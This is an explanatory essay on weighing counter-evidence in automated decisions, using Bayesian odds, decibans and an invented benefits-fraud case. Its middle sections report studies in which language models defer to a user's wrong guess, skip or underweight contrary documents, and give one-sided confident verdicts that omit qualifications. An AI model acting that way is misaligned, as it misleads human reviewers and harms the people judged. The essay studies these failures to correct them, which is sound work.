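# Counter-evidence in automated judgments: how to weigh it and show it to human reviewers

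## What counter-evidence is and where a judgment system loses it

An automated judgment is a verdict that a computer program reaches from evidence. The question may be whether a patient has a disease, a news claim is true, or somebody on welfare has hidden income. The program usually reports its verdict with a degree of confidence, often to a human official who makes or confirms the decision. Counter-evidence is evidence against the verdict. More exactly, it is any finding that is more probable if the statement under judgment is false than if it is true.

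Governments run many of these programs. According to *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a public register of government algorithms listed more than 100 systems by November 2025. Their uses include welfare fraud detection and tax investigation. Not all of them make decisions without human involvement. The ICO's draft guide to the law, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), reserves the term "automated decision-making" for decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and no meaningful human involvement. Many organisations therefore describe their systems as "decision support". But the draft defines "decision" broadly, as "a conclusion or outcome reached after consideration or analysis" that may influence the actions taken, as quoted by the law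 firm Wiggin. Under that definition, a fraud flag might already be a decision before an official reviews it.

### From question to decision

A judgment system starts with a hypothesis, the statement it has to judge, such as "this claimant hid income". It searches for evidence by querying databases or retrieving documents, or it uses a file it is given. Then it weights each finding by how strongly the finding supports or contradicts the hypothesis. It combines the weights into a single degree of confidence and turns that into a verdict, commonly by checking it against a threshold. A report gives the verdict, and whatever reasons the designers chose to include, to a reviewer, the person who makes or confirms the decision. Some systems decide clear cases themselves and send only the rest to a reviewer, a step called referral.

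These steps are easier to see in some systems than in others. A language model that receives a file and a question may weigh, combine and report the evidence in one stretch of text, with no intermediate number for anyone to inspect. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) contrasts judges that gather their own evidence with judges that cannot search beyond the text they receive. If the decisive fact is missing from that text and the model doesn't already know it, the second kind of judge can only rely on its prior assumptions.

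### A benefits case

In an invented case, a benefits agency runs a program that looks for hidden income. One claimant declared no earnings for the claim period, the months for which the agency paid. The program finds in the tax data that an employer reported wages for this person in the same tax year. It also finds unexplained deposits in the claimant's bank account. Both findings support the suspicion of hidden income.

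Two other items count against it. A payslip shows that the income fell outside the claim period, and a letter from the employer dates the end of the job to before the claim began. The payslip greatly weakens the tax match because it accounts for the same wages, but it doesn't explain the deposits. An official who saw all four items would have to weigh them carefully.

Social Security Scotland's *Pension Age Disability Payment decision making guide* requires officials to consider all the relevant information they have. When items conflict in a way that matters, officials must consider the value of each one and decide which is more likely to be accurate. They start "from a position of trust" and decide on the balance of probabilities, so an account need only be more likely true than not.

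### Probability, odds and the likelihood ratio

A program needs "more likely than not" expressed as a number, such as a probability between 0 and 1. Odds express the same information as the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), a racehorse with 7-to-5 odds of winning has a 7/12 chance of winning and a 5/12 chance of losing.

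The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a single finding bears on a hypothesis. It is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 means support and a ratio below 1 means counter-evidence. At exactly 1 the finding is uninformative. Taking a finding into account then requires one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

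The prior odds are the odds before the finding comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

The encyclopedia's figures for J. Doe, a randomly chosen American alive on January 1, 2000, illustrate the rule. Of about 275 million such people, 2.4 million died that year, so the prior odds that Doe died were 2.4 to 272.6, or roughly 0.0088. If Doe was 75 or older, the likelihood ratio is about 10, because about 57% of those who died were in that age group, compared with 5.6% of those who lived. The posterior odds are then about 0.089, and the probability is about 0.082. If Doe was under 75, that is counter-evidence to the hypothesis that Doe died. Of those who died, 43% were under 75, compared with 94% of the survivors, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.46 and the odds fall by more than half.

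Doe was still very probably alive after a finding that multiplied the odds of death by ten, because death in any one year is rare and the prior odds were therefore low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* makes the same point about medicine, where a diagnosis should take into account how common each disorder is in the patient's group. For the benefits program, the prior odds should reflect how often claimants like this one hide income. If few do, the tax match has to be very strong evidence to make guilt likely.

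People also confuse two probabilities that differ widely in the Doe figures. Most of the people who died were old (57%), but few of the old people died (8%). Similarly, an agency may know from past cases that most people who hid income had unexplained deposits. It does not follow that most people with unexplained deposits hid income, because many honest claimants have deposits from borrowing from a sister or selling a bicycle.

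### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, weigh or report evidence in ways that favour a conclusion one already holds or that somebody has suggested. In *Confirmation Bias*, a long review of the psychological research, Nickerson (1998) distinguishes weighing evidence to reach a conclusion from building a case for a conclusion already drawn. Lawyers build cases openly as part of their job, but Nickerson uses "confirmation bias" mainly for people who do it without noticing. In the research he reviews, people do this even on questions in which they have no stake.

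The bias takes three forms, all of which can occur in the benefits office. In biased seeking, an investigator who suspects the claimant might ask the bank for another year of statements but never write to the employer. In biased weighing, the investigator has the payslip but supposes it could be forged, while taking the deposits at face value. In biased reporting, the investigator knows about all four findings but writes down only two. Nickerson describes experiments on this last form, in which people asked about a controversial issue mostly gave reasons for the side they favoured. In one of them, participants were able to give reasons for the other side when someone explicitly asked.

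Much of this comes from ignoring the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Nickerson cites a series of studies in which people asked how probable a finding was if their hypothesis was true, but never how probable it was if the hypothesis was false. An investigator who thinks "deposits are just what I'd expect from someone hiding income" makes the same mistake. How strongly the deposits support that suspicion depends on how often honest claimants have them too.

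Language models show this bias too. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven models work out a hidden rule about numbers by proposing test cases. The models often chose tests that fitted their current guess over tests that might have refuted it. Choosing tests this way can cause a model to miss counter-evidence, even if it has no desire for its guess to be right.

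### Four places where counter-evidence drops out

A judgment system can lose counter-evidence at four points. It may never look for the evidence, find it but give it too little weight or none, combine it into a total that doesn't show it separately, or leave it out of the report.

An experiment by Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, shows the earlier losses as they happen. They gave language models a search tool, a question, and a small collection of invented documents, some supporting the right answer and others a wrong one. In some trials, the user also offered the wrong answer as a guess and asked the model to check it. Xiao and Yu recorded whether the model's searches returned any document against the guess, whether the model opened one, and its final answer.

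OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna lost counter-evidence at the search step. After a wrong guess, the share of trials in which it found any counter-evidence fell by 55.5 percentage points, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. Luna tended to put the suggested name into its queries, and a keyword search for a name returns pages that contain that name. Xiao and Yu cannot say how much of the loss came from a preference for the guess and how much from the wording of the queries, but the result for the person under suspicion is the same. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next lost most of its counter-evidence one step later. Most of its searches still returned the documents, but it opened them much less often (a drop of 32.5 points). The benefits program would fail in this way if a search of the claimant's file listed the employer's letter and the program never opened it.

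MiniMax M2.5 usually opened the counter-evidence, but in 45% of the trials where it did, it still wrongly answered with the user's candidate. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 also became less accurate, although what they found and opened barely changed. These models saw the evidence but gave it too little weight, perhaps because they were attached to a hypothesis or because they deferred to the user. Three other Claude models showed no detectable effect. The documents were only about 17 words each, and a real claimant's file would be harder to assess.

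A judge can also discount evidence because a more official-looking source contradicts it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether language-model judges notice that a document is out of date. Working from the texts alone, a Gemini model caught 22 of 24 such faults. When the experimenters added a line from an incomplete record listing the document as "in force", it caught 4. GPT-5.5's catches fell from 24 to 10. Labelling the line an unverified note brought back most of the catches for both judges, but also the false alarms they had raised when working from the texts alone. A judge in the benefits case could make the same mistake, since a tax database looks far more authoritative than a photographed payslip. Some programs would leave the payslip out entirely because their designers provided no field for it, which is equivalent to giving it a likelihood ratio of 1.

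Totals erase counter-evidence even when the program is unbiased. Suppose the program weighs all four findings correctly, and the payslip and the letter exactly cancel the tax match and the deposits. The posterior odds then equal the prior odds, so the program's output for this claimant is identical to its output for someone about whom it has found nothing. Yet the claimant's file is in conflict, with substantial evidence on both sides, while the other file has missing evidence, with little on either side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example with an urn. The ratio of red to black draws is 3 after 750 red and 250 black, and also after three red and one black. The ratio records the net evidence but not how much there was on each side.

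The last place a judgment system can lose counter-evidence is its report. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) describes a panel of three language models checking the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted the claim for healthy people but qualified this for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel could have answered "conflicting", but it answered "refutes" with a mean confidence of 0.96. A reader who sees only that verdict won't learn about the qualification for patients with lung disease.

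In figures the ICO cites, 84% of organisations that use AI say they check its output. But a second check may miss omissions, because a checker who sees only the report has to notice that something is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) measured how well eight designs of model judge could tell a faulty clinical note from a correct version of the same note, with 0.50 equal to chance. The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the fault was added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. Human reviewers may do better, but an official in the benefits office who reads "tax match; unexplained deposits" has no particular reason to ask about a payslip.

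The right repair depends on which of the four has happened. A better search would help a program that never wrote to the employer, but not one that had the letter and dropped it from the report.

### Why designers suppress it, and what that costs

A judgment system can lose counter-evidence without anyone intending it, because some incentives favour one-sided answers. Nickerson cites a study in which many participants rated one-sided arguments above two-sided ones, and another in which mock jurors who built a single account of events were more confident than those who weighed both sides. Language models can acquire a similar bias in training. Developers often use reward models, programs that score a model's answers so that training can favour the high-scoring ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. All five scored a wrong answer higher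 when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged, and their accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was the hedged one. A developer who trains a model on such scores gets confident verdicts without having chosen to favour them.

Organisations adopt these systems largely for efficiency and speed, as the ICO notes, and each case referred to an official costs money and reduces those gains. Models also refer few cases on their own. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that 11 leading models almost never declined a question, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer, even though they were allowed to decline and were told the penalty.

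Speed is the most respectable of the motives. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof that a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. But learning often has hidden costs, as Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* points out, and these have to be balanced against the quality of the choice. Such costs can justify a program's not writing to every employer in the country, but they don't justify ignoring a payslip already in the file, which would take almost no extra time to check. Good's result also concerns someone who bears the consequences of their own choice, whereas in the benefits case the agency saves the time and the claimant is harmed by the mistake.

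Under what philosophers call the principle of total evidence, one should "conditionalize one’s degrees of belief on one’s total evidence" (Schurz, 2024, *The Principle of Total Evidence*), which means basing one's confidence on everything one knows. A program that drops the payslip breaks this rule, so its confidence in the claimant's guilt is too high. If the agency refers only doubtful cases to an official, that inflated confidence also makes a referral less likely, and an official may never read the file of the claimant with the best documents.

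## Searching for evidence on both sides

A program can base its confidence on all the evidence it has and still be badly wrong about a claimant if the search for that evidence was one-sided. Suppose the benefits program queries the tax database and the bank, finds the tax match and the deposits, and then stops. It could find the same two things about a second claimant, who really did hide income and has no payslip. Any rule for weighting and combining evidence would return the same confidence for both claimants, because its inputs would be the same. Somebody has to look for the payslip to tell the two cases apart.

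Language models that run their own searches add to the problem because each step depends on the one before. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, describe how an early supporting document can lead a model to write similar queries, open more supporting results and stop before it finds any counter-evidence. The resulting report leaves out the counter-evidence, even though every citation in it may be accurate.

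They also propose a statistical correction, which is useful here mainly because it shows how much one would have to know to correct the bias. Each document in a fixed pool has a score between −1 and 1 for the direction and strength of its evidence. The correction estimates the average score of the whole pool from the few documents the model opened. It predicts a score for every document, then adjusts the average of those predictions by the prediction errors on the opened documents. An error counts for more if the model was unlikely to open that document, or unlikely to keep searching for that long. The basic version removes the bias on average, provided that the program logged those probabilities and every document had some chance of selection. A more stable version cut the average error by only 9.2% on questions from systematic reviews, but by 60.1% with a public research agent on other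 questions.

If the program can never reach some of the documents, the method gives only a range for the average score. Suppose a claimant's file has four documents, and two of them, the payslip and the employer's letter, are in places the program cannot search. The two it can read average 0.5. The other two could average anything from −1 to 1, so the average for the whole file lies between −0.25 and 0.75, and the program can't tell which side the evidence favours.

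### Wason's number rule

People search one-sidedly too. In a classic experiment reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, they wrote down triples of their own, with reasons, and he told them whether each one fitted. They were to announce a rule only when highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

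Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement. One 19-year-old tried 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5. All of them fitted, and she announced that each number was the previous one plus two. Every triple that fits her guess also fits the true rule, so more tests of this kind could never have shown that she was wrong. Trying 2, 6, 10 would have, because it fits the true rule but not her guess. She tried it only after Wason had told her she was wrong.

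For each student, Wason divided the number of triples that were incompatible with the student's stated reasons by the number that were compatible. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the six students whose first announcement was right and 0.24 for the 22 whose first announcement was wrong. The successful students also tried more triples before their first announcement, an average of eight, compared with fewer than four.

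Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue against mostly testing cases where the hypothesis predicts a "no". They call the students' habit of checking cases where one expects to find the property in question a positive test strategy. It fails in Wason's task because the obvious guesses are narrower than the rule. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the guess "increasing by two" would have been too broad, and only a triple that fit the guess, such as 1, 3, 5, could have exposed the error.

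Positive tests, which check the cases a hypothesis picks out, are the better way to find mistakes when the property is rare and the hypothesis picks out about the right number of cases. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claimants hide income, and a fraud rule flags 200 people, 80 of whom do. The rule has flagged 120 honest people and missed 120 dishonest ones. An auditor finds a mistake 60% of the time when checking a flagged claimant, and about 1.2% of the time when checking one of the 9,800 others. If p is the share of claimants who hide income, the first rate is (1 − p)/p times the second, or 49 times here.

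"Looking for disconfirmation" can mean checking cases where the hypothesis predicts a "no", or running whichever check is most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. Klayman and Ha think that people have often confused the two. The second is the one worth doing. For a single claimant, that favours writing to the employer over requesting more bank statements, since the employer's answer is more likely to differ between honest and dishonest claimants.

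People found a 1980 variant of Wason's task much easier than the original. The experimenters sorted triples into "DAX" and "MED" instead of saying "yes" and "no". Participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated MED as a second rule and ran positive tests on that too. Naming the opposite hypothesis was apparently enough to get people to investigate it.

### Instructions that help language models

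Jhaveri and colleagues tried to make language models search for evidence on both sides, using two techniques that psychologists had developed for people. In their number-rule experiment, a model saw one triple that fitted a hidden rule, then had 45 rounds in which to guess the rule and test a new triple. In the Dual-Goal condition, it had to state a DAX rule and a MED rule each round. In the Think-in-Opposites condition, it was told to pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature.

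The instructions raised the share of rules discovered from 42% to 56% on average. That average is representative of only the six of the eleven models that write out their reasoning before they answer. (Three Qwen models count twice, once with reasoning and once without.) Among the five that answered directly, the Think-in-Opposites instruction raised the success rate by about six percentage points, and the Dual-Goal instruction lowered it by six.

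Reasoning alone did not remove the bias. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B found 41% of the rules instead of 33%, but its ratio of incompatible to compatible tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Adding the Think-in-Opposites instruction raised the ratio to 0.54 and the success rate to 61%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, improved by only five points with either instruction, from 73% to 78%, so today's models may benefit less.

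To avoid depending on an instruction in every prompt, the experimenters recorded the tests that models proposed under Think-in-Opposites and trained models to produce them without the instruction, a method called distillation. Qwen3-32B, trained on its own recorded tests, found 64% of the rules, up from 41%. Its success rate also rose from 57% to 77% in a game it had not trained on, in which the player works out which objects switch on a machine. The untrained model did better in that game when given the instruction, at 86%. The smaller Qwen3-8B gained only two points in the machine game, which could easily be chance, but it got much better at correcting its own wrong answers to competition maths problems. It solved 60% of one set within five retries, compared with 33% before.

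The habit of testing the other side can carry over to new tasks, but unevenly. These games are also easier than judging a benefits file, since every test gets an immediate and correct answer. In their search experiment, Xiao and Yu tested instructions to seek counter-evidence or read both sides, with mixed results. In some cases a model opened counter-evidence more often and became less accurate. In others accuracy improved with little change in what the model opened. An agency that adds such an instruction should check its effect on the verdicts as well as on the searches.

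### Searching for the claim and for its negation

Building the second search into the program is more dependable, because the search then runs whatever the model's current verdict is. *Contradiction to Consensus* (Biswas and Uzuner, 2026) describes a fact-checking system that does this. A language model writes a negated version of each claim, and the system searches for both versions on Wikipedia, Google and PubMed (a database of medical research). It keeps the sentences closest in meaning to each version, merges the two sets, and passes the best-ranked sentences to a model that judges the claim.

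Across four collections of claims and five models, adding the negation typically raised accuracy by 2% to 10% in relative terms. When Llama 70B judged scientific claims from Google results, for instance, accuracy rose from 55.0% to 60.7%. Accuracy fell for a few combinations, such as Llama 405B with Wikipedia, which dropped from 37.9% to 34.0% on a set of contested social and political claims.

I would expect a cleaner design to do better.

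The system ranks the merged sentences only by their similarity to the original claim, which may push the counter-evidence back down the list. Its formula for removing duplicates, read literally, also discards any sentence that both searches return. Some of the negations don't contradict the original claim. For example, one changes the claim that low birth weight accounts for 5% of deaths around birth to say that 95% of those deaths are not due to low birth weight, which means the same thing.

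Putting "not" in the query is also risky. In *NevIR*, Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2023) had search models rank two documents that differed only by a negation, and most did no better than a random ranking. *Reproducing NevIR* (2025) found that newer models handle negation better. But in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) still describe queries with negation as a weak point for models that match texts by learned numerical representations.

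The benefits program can avoid the difficulty by searching for what an honest claimant's file would contain, such as "final payslip", "employment end date" or "wages paid before the claim". These are better queries than "did not hide income" because they describe documents that might exist.

### Budgets and separate searchers

Both searches need a rule for when to stop. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) notes that stopping too early can leave the evidence one-sided, while retrieving more can add noise. The system in that paper uses a separate scorer to rate, from 0 to 1, whether the evidence is sufficient. The search ends when the score reaches 0.8 or after four rounds. In one version, the scorer is a small neural network trained for the job, so the model that searches does not also judge whether it has found enough evidence.

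A simpler safeguard is to give each side the same number of queries and the same number of documents to open, which an auditor can easily check. An equal split has not been shown to be optimal, and by Klayman and Ha's reasoning, the next query should be the one most likely to overturn the verdict. But a program that already leans towards guilt may be bad at identifying that query. The search for counter-evidence should also use its full budget, even if the program's confidence in guilt passes the threshold halfway through.

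It helps to collect the results of both searches before anyone judges them. Xiao and Yu gave models three search or reading steps and a first page of results with one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. Moving the misleading document to the top made nine of ten models adopt the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models instead received all the evidence in full at the start, the order had a detectable effect on only one of them. Providing the full texts also removed the need to choose which documents to open, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. That choice also matters. With the misleading document on top, Claude Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the correct document, but did so in 43% of the 142 where it didn't.

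It may also help to give the opposing side its own searcher. In another part of the experiment, models started with a record of ten search steps that had led nowhere. Compared with a neutral record of the same length, this made Qwen3-Next 63.5 points less likely to switch to a productive line of search. The effect on the other models was much smaller, and one showed none. Describing the failed steps as somebody else's work made no detectable difference. If that holds more widely, a second searcher that receives the first one's log may get stuck on the same unproductive line of search. It should start from the question alone, without the log or the first searcher's conclusion, since an earlier verdict can also sway a model.

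An agent assigned to argue the opposing side achieves less if it cannot search for evidence supporting that side. The panel in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) has a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, all GPT-5.5 agents that receive the same evidence. Such a skeptic can object that nobody has established when the job ended, but it cannot write to the employer. *Tool-MAD* (2026) splits the search by source. One debater searches a fixed collection of documents and the other searches the live web, and each answers before seeing the other's response. The benefits agency would do better to assign one searcher to each side and let both use every source, because the tax database might contain the date that clears the claimant.

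### What a missing payslip counts for

Sometimes the search for counter-evidence finds nothing. How much that should count against the claimant depends on whether the program really looked, and how well.

Suppose the agency knows from past cases that a proper search finds an exculpating payslip, one that places the income outside the claim period, for 50% of honest claimants and 5% of dishonest ones. (A few dishonest claimants have a genuine payslip for one job and hide the income from another.) The likelihood ratios follow directly:

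| What happened | Probability if the claimant hid income | Probability if honest | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search found the payslip | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1/10 |
| Search found no payslip | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| Nobody searched, so no payslip in the file | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the file would lack a payslip whether or not the claimant was honest, so its absence is not evidence either way. A system that did not search for a payslip must not count its absence as evidence against the claimant.

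If 200 of 1,000 suspected claimants hid income, the prior odds of guilt are 1 to 4. A search finds payslips for 400 honest claimants and 10 dishonest ones. For these 410 people, the probability of guilt falls from 20% to about 2%. The other 590 include 190 who hid income, so their probability rises to about 32%. That rise is justified only because the same search lowered the probability for others. A program that skips the search but still multiplies the odds by 1.9 gives all 1,000 claimants a probability of about 32%, when only 20% of them are guilty.

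Suppose a less thorough search finds only half the payslips that the proper one would, for honest and dishonest claimants alike, so it finds them for 25% of honest claimants and 2.5% of dishonest ones. A payslip that turns up is still equally strong evidence, with a ratio of 1/10. But a failed search now has a ratio of 0.975/0.75, or 1.3, instead of 1.9. This ratio gets closer to 1 as the search becomes less thorough.

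The rates also have to fit the person's circumstances. If an employer paid in cash and never issued payslips, the search would fail for honest and dishonest workers alike, so the failure should carry no weight. Applying the general ratio of 1.9 to these workers would penalise them for their employer's bookkeeping.

The program needs to record what it searched, because a blank field labelled "payslip" could mean that a search found nothing or that nobody tried, and those two cases need different ratios. It should store "found", "searched and not found" and "not searched" as separate values. For each search, it should also keep the query, the source, the date, the results, the documents it opened and the reason it stopped. If the only search was a keyword query to a database that holds no payslips, the correct ratio is 1, however the program labelled the result.

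## Giving each piece of evidence a signed weight

Once the program has recorded what it found and where it looked, each entry needs a weight with a sign. The likelihood ratio supplies both, but ratios are awkward to compare by eye. Few people see at once that 1/20 is exactly as strong as 20. Logarithms remove the difficulty because they turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into an addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

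The last term is the weight of evidence. It is positive for support, negative for counter-evidence and zero for an uninformative finding. The usual unit is the deciban, which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of 10 is +10 decibans and a ratio of 1/10 is −10. Good's *Weight of Evidence* (1985) suggests memorising that factors of 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 and 20 are very close to 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 13 decibans. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 5/4. Good thinks this is roughly the smallest difference in evidence that people can perceive, so whole numbers are precise enough.

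### Turing's scale

Alan Turing used decibans in the Second World War to help break the German navy's Enigma cipher. Good was his main statistical assistant in 1941. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979), Good traces the name to Banbury, the town where printers produced the tens of thousands of sheets on which the codebreakers entered their scores.

Turing's own wartime account, *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (typeset edition, 2015), has a worked example about a man who may have died of heart failure. Two-thirds of men who die of heart failure die in bed, compared with a quarter of other men, so learning that he died in bed is worth 4.3 decibans. His father's death from heart failure adds 3.8, and his ground-floor bedroom adds 10. The prior odds of 1 to 4 are worth −6. The total is 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1. (Turing admitted that his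 facts were "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate".)

Turing contributed the unit and a practical way of keeping score, but the idea is older. Good notes that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this logarithm the weight of evidence in 1878, and *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?*, on the site Bayesian Spectacles, points out that statisticians had published on such ratios before Turing used them.

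Good also shows why the scale has to be logarithmic. A weight should depend only on how probable the finding is under each hypothesis, and the weights of successive findings should add up. Only the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, in whatever unit, meets both conditions. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) similarly finds that any consistent version of the scores used in MYCIN, an early medical expert system, is the likelihood ratio on a different scale.

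### Why the sign is forced

Let *a* be the probability of a finding if the claimant hid income, and *b* its probability if the claimant is honest. If *a* is larger than *b*, then 1 − *a* is smaller than 1 − *b*, so the ratio for a proper search that finds nothing, (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*), is below 1. A program that adds points for a tax match therefore has to deduct points when it checks the tax data and finds no match.

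The weight of a match can differ a lot in size from the weight of no match. Suppose the tax data shows a match for 60% of claimants who hid income and 3% of honest ones. A match is then worth +13 decibans, and the lack of one is worth −4. If 10% of claimants hide income, 8.7% of all claimants will have a match, and their probability of guilt rises to 69%. For the other 91.3%, it falls to 4.4%. The average across all claimants is still 10%, the same as before the check.

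*Conservation of Expected Evidence*, on the site Read the Sequences, concludes that nobody can set out to confirm a theory, only to test it. It gives the example of the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, where a bad life was taken as proof of the accused's guilt, and so was a good one, because witches supposedly try to appear virtuous. A fraud investigator makes the same mistake by counting unexplained deposits as a sign of hidden income and a clean bank account as a sign of being paid in cash.

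An agency can test a program for this kind of reasoning without knowing who was guilty. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had language models reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions and academic paper reviews, while another model rated how strongly they expressed a belief at the start and at the end. If a model responds only to evidence, its starting belief should not predict which way it will move. In most settings it did, because the models tended to move further towards what they already believed. On questions with checkable answers, a stronger tendency to do this was associated with lower accuracy. The study used models of the GPT-4o and Llama 4 generation, so the size of the effect may be out of date, but the test works on any program that logs its confidence at two points.

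The sign also depends on the hypothesis. In *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, Good (2003) imagines a murder with two suspects, a marksman and a dog. Skill with a gun counts against the marksman if the victim was shot, but not if the victim was bitten. Similarly, a payslip supports "this person had a job that year" and counts against "this person hid income during the claim". A program that adds points for every payslip as "evidence of employment" has the wrong sign when it is judging whether the person hid income.

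### The benefits case in numbers

The table gives invented frequencies for all four findings. The last column applies only if the program made a proper search and found nothing.

| Finding | Probability if the claimant hid income | Probability if honest | Likelihood ratio | Decibans | Decibans if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax match | 0.60 | 0.03 | 20 | +13 | −4 |
| Unexplained deposits | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | +6 | −6 |
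| Payslip from outside the claim period | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1/10 | −10 | +3 |
| Employer's letter | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1/5 | −7 | +3 |

The claimant's file contains all four, so the net score is 13 + 6 − 10 − 7 = +2 decibans. That multiplies the odds by 1.6. A prior probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or −9.5 decibans. Adding 2 gives −7.5 decibans, or a probability of about 15%.

Now suppose the program sets the two negative items to zero. The net score becomes +19, the total becomes +9.5, and the probability of guilt rises to about 90%. Dropping those 17 decibans of counter-evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by about 50, so a claimant who is probably innocent looks very likely to be guilty.

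Adding the weights assumes that the findings are independent of each other, both among dishonest claimants and among honest ones. The payslip and the tax match concern the same wages, so independence is only a starting assumption here.

The prior also should not include evidence that will be weighed later. Good warns jurors not to hold it against the accused that they are on trial, since the evidence that put them there will come up again in court. Similarly, if the program opened this file because of the tax match, the prior has to be the rate of hidden income among claimants in general. Using the rate among people with tax matches would count the match twice.

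Correct weights can still mislead about an individual. Among 1,000 claimants with these frequencies, 60 dishonest people have a tax match, and so do 27 honest ones. Turing worked out how often evidence misleads when weights follow a bell curve, a result Good calls "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics". If the evidence favours the truth by 16 decibans on average, there is a one in six chance that it favours the truth by less than 4 decibans. In one case in 740, it favours the wrong answer by a factor of more than 100, so an agency that screened 740,000 people with such evidence could expect about 1,000 of these cases.

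### Where the weights come from

The most direct method is to count past cases. *a* is the share of proven hidden-income cases in which the finding appeared, and *b* is the same share among claimants who turned out to be honest. The ratio can also be calculated from studies of error rates. According to *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements* (2024), when a forensic expert declares a match, the likelihood ratio is (1 − false negative rate) / false positive rate. If the tax-matching software misses 40% of dishonest claimants and wrongly flags 3% of honest ones, the ratio is 0.60/0.03, or 20. This ratio is valid only for cases like those in the study.

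Agencies often lack good figures for honest claimants because they mostly investigate people they already suspect. To get them, they would need to check a random sample in full. Small samples can also exaggerate the weight of a finding. If none of 40 proven cases included an employer's letter, the raw estimate of *a* is zero, and a single letter would clear anybody. In *Split the Labor*, Wu (2026) recommends a standard correction that adds one imaginary case with the finding and one without, which makes the estimate 1/42. If half of honest claimants have such a letter, it is worth about −13 decibans, which is strong evidence but not proof.

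Hand-set weights can give the wrong result even if they rank the sources correctly. Suppose a weak source reports a problem in 55% of guilty cases and 35% of innocent ones, and a strong source does so in 95% and 5%. Four independent reports from weak sources are worth about 8 decibans together, while one report from a strong source is worth about 13. With weights of 0.3 and 1.0, which Wu says are typical of systems in use, the four weak reports score 1.2 in total, higher than the strong report's 1.0.

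Where there are no counts, experts can estimate the weight. Good thinks it is easier to judge the ratio directly than to judge two tiny probabilities separately. He also suggests that experts give a range, such as "as likely as not between −12 and −8". These ranges are easy to combine if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. If each of the four findings has a range of ±2 decibans, the net score has a range of ±4. The probability that the claimant hid income is then as likely as not to be between about 7% and 31%, so the 15% estimate is imprecise.

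*Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (2020) converts clinical geneticists' verbal guidelines into points. Geneticists use these guidelines to decide whether a genetic variant causes disease. The points are proportional to the logarithm of the odds, so laboratories can check the value of each type of data against results. The paper lists as weaknesses that the points assume a narrow range of prior probabilities and that users may not realise they are applying Bayes' rule.

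A third option is to fit a model to past outcomes and use its scores. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) points out that a weight of evidence can take any value and is neutral at zero, so a score between 0 and 1 is not a weight. The score must first be calibrated, which means adjusting it until cases with a stated ratio of 10 turn up ten times as often among the guilty as among the innocent. For judges that only answer yes or no, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) derives the weight from measured accuracy. A judge that is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct, gets +6 decibans for "yes" and −6 for "no", while one that is right 50% of the time gets zero for either answer.

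Language models badly need this calibration. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis, revealed experimental results one at a time and asked how probable the hypothesis was after each. The change in log-odds after a result is the weight the model gave it. On average, every model gave positive weights to supporting results and negative weights to refuting ones.

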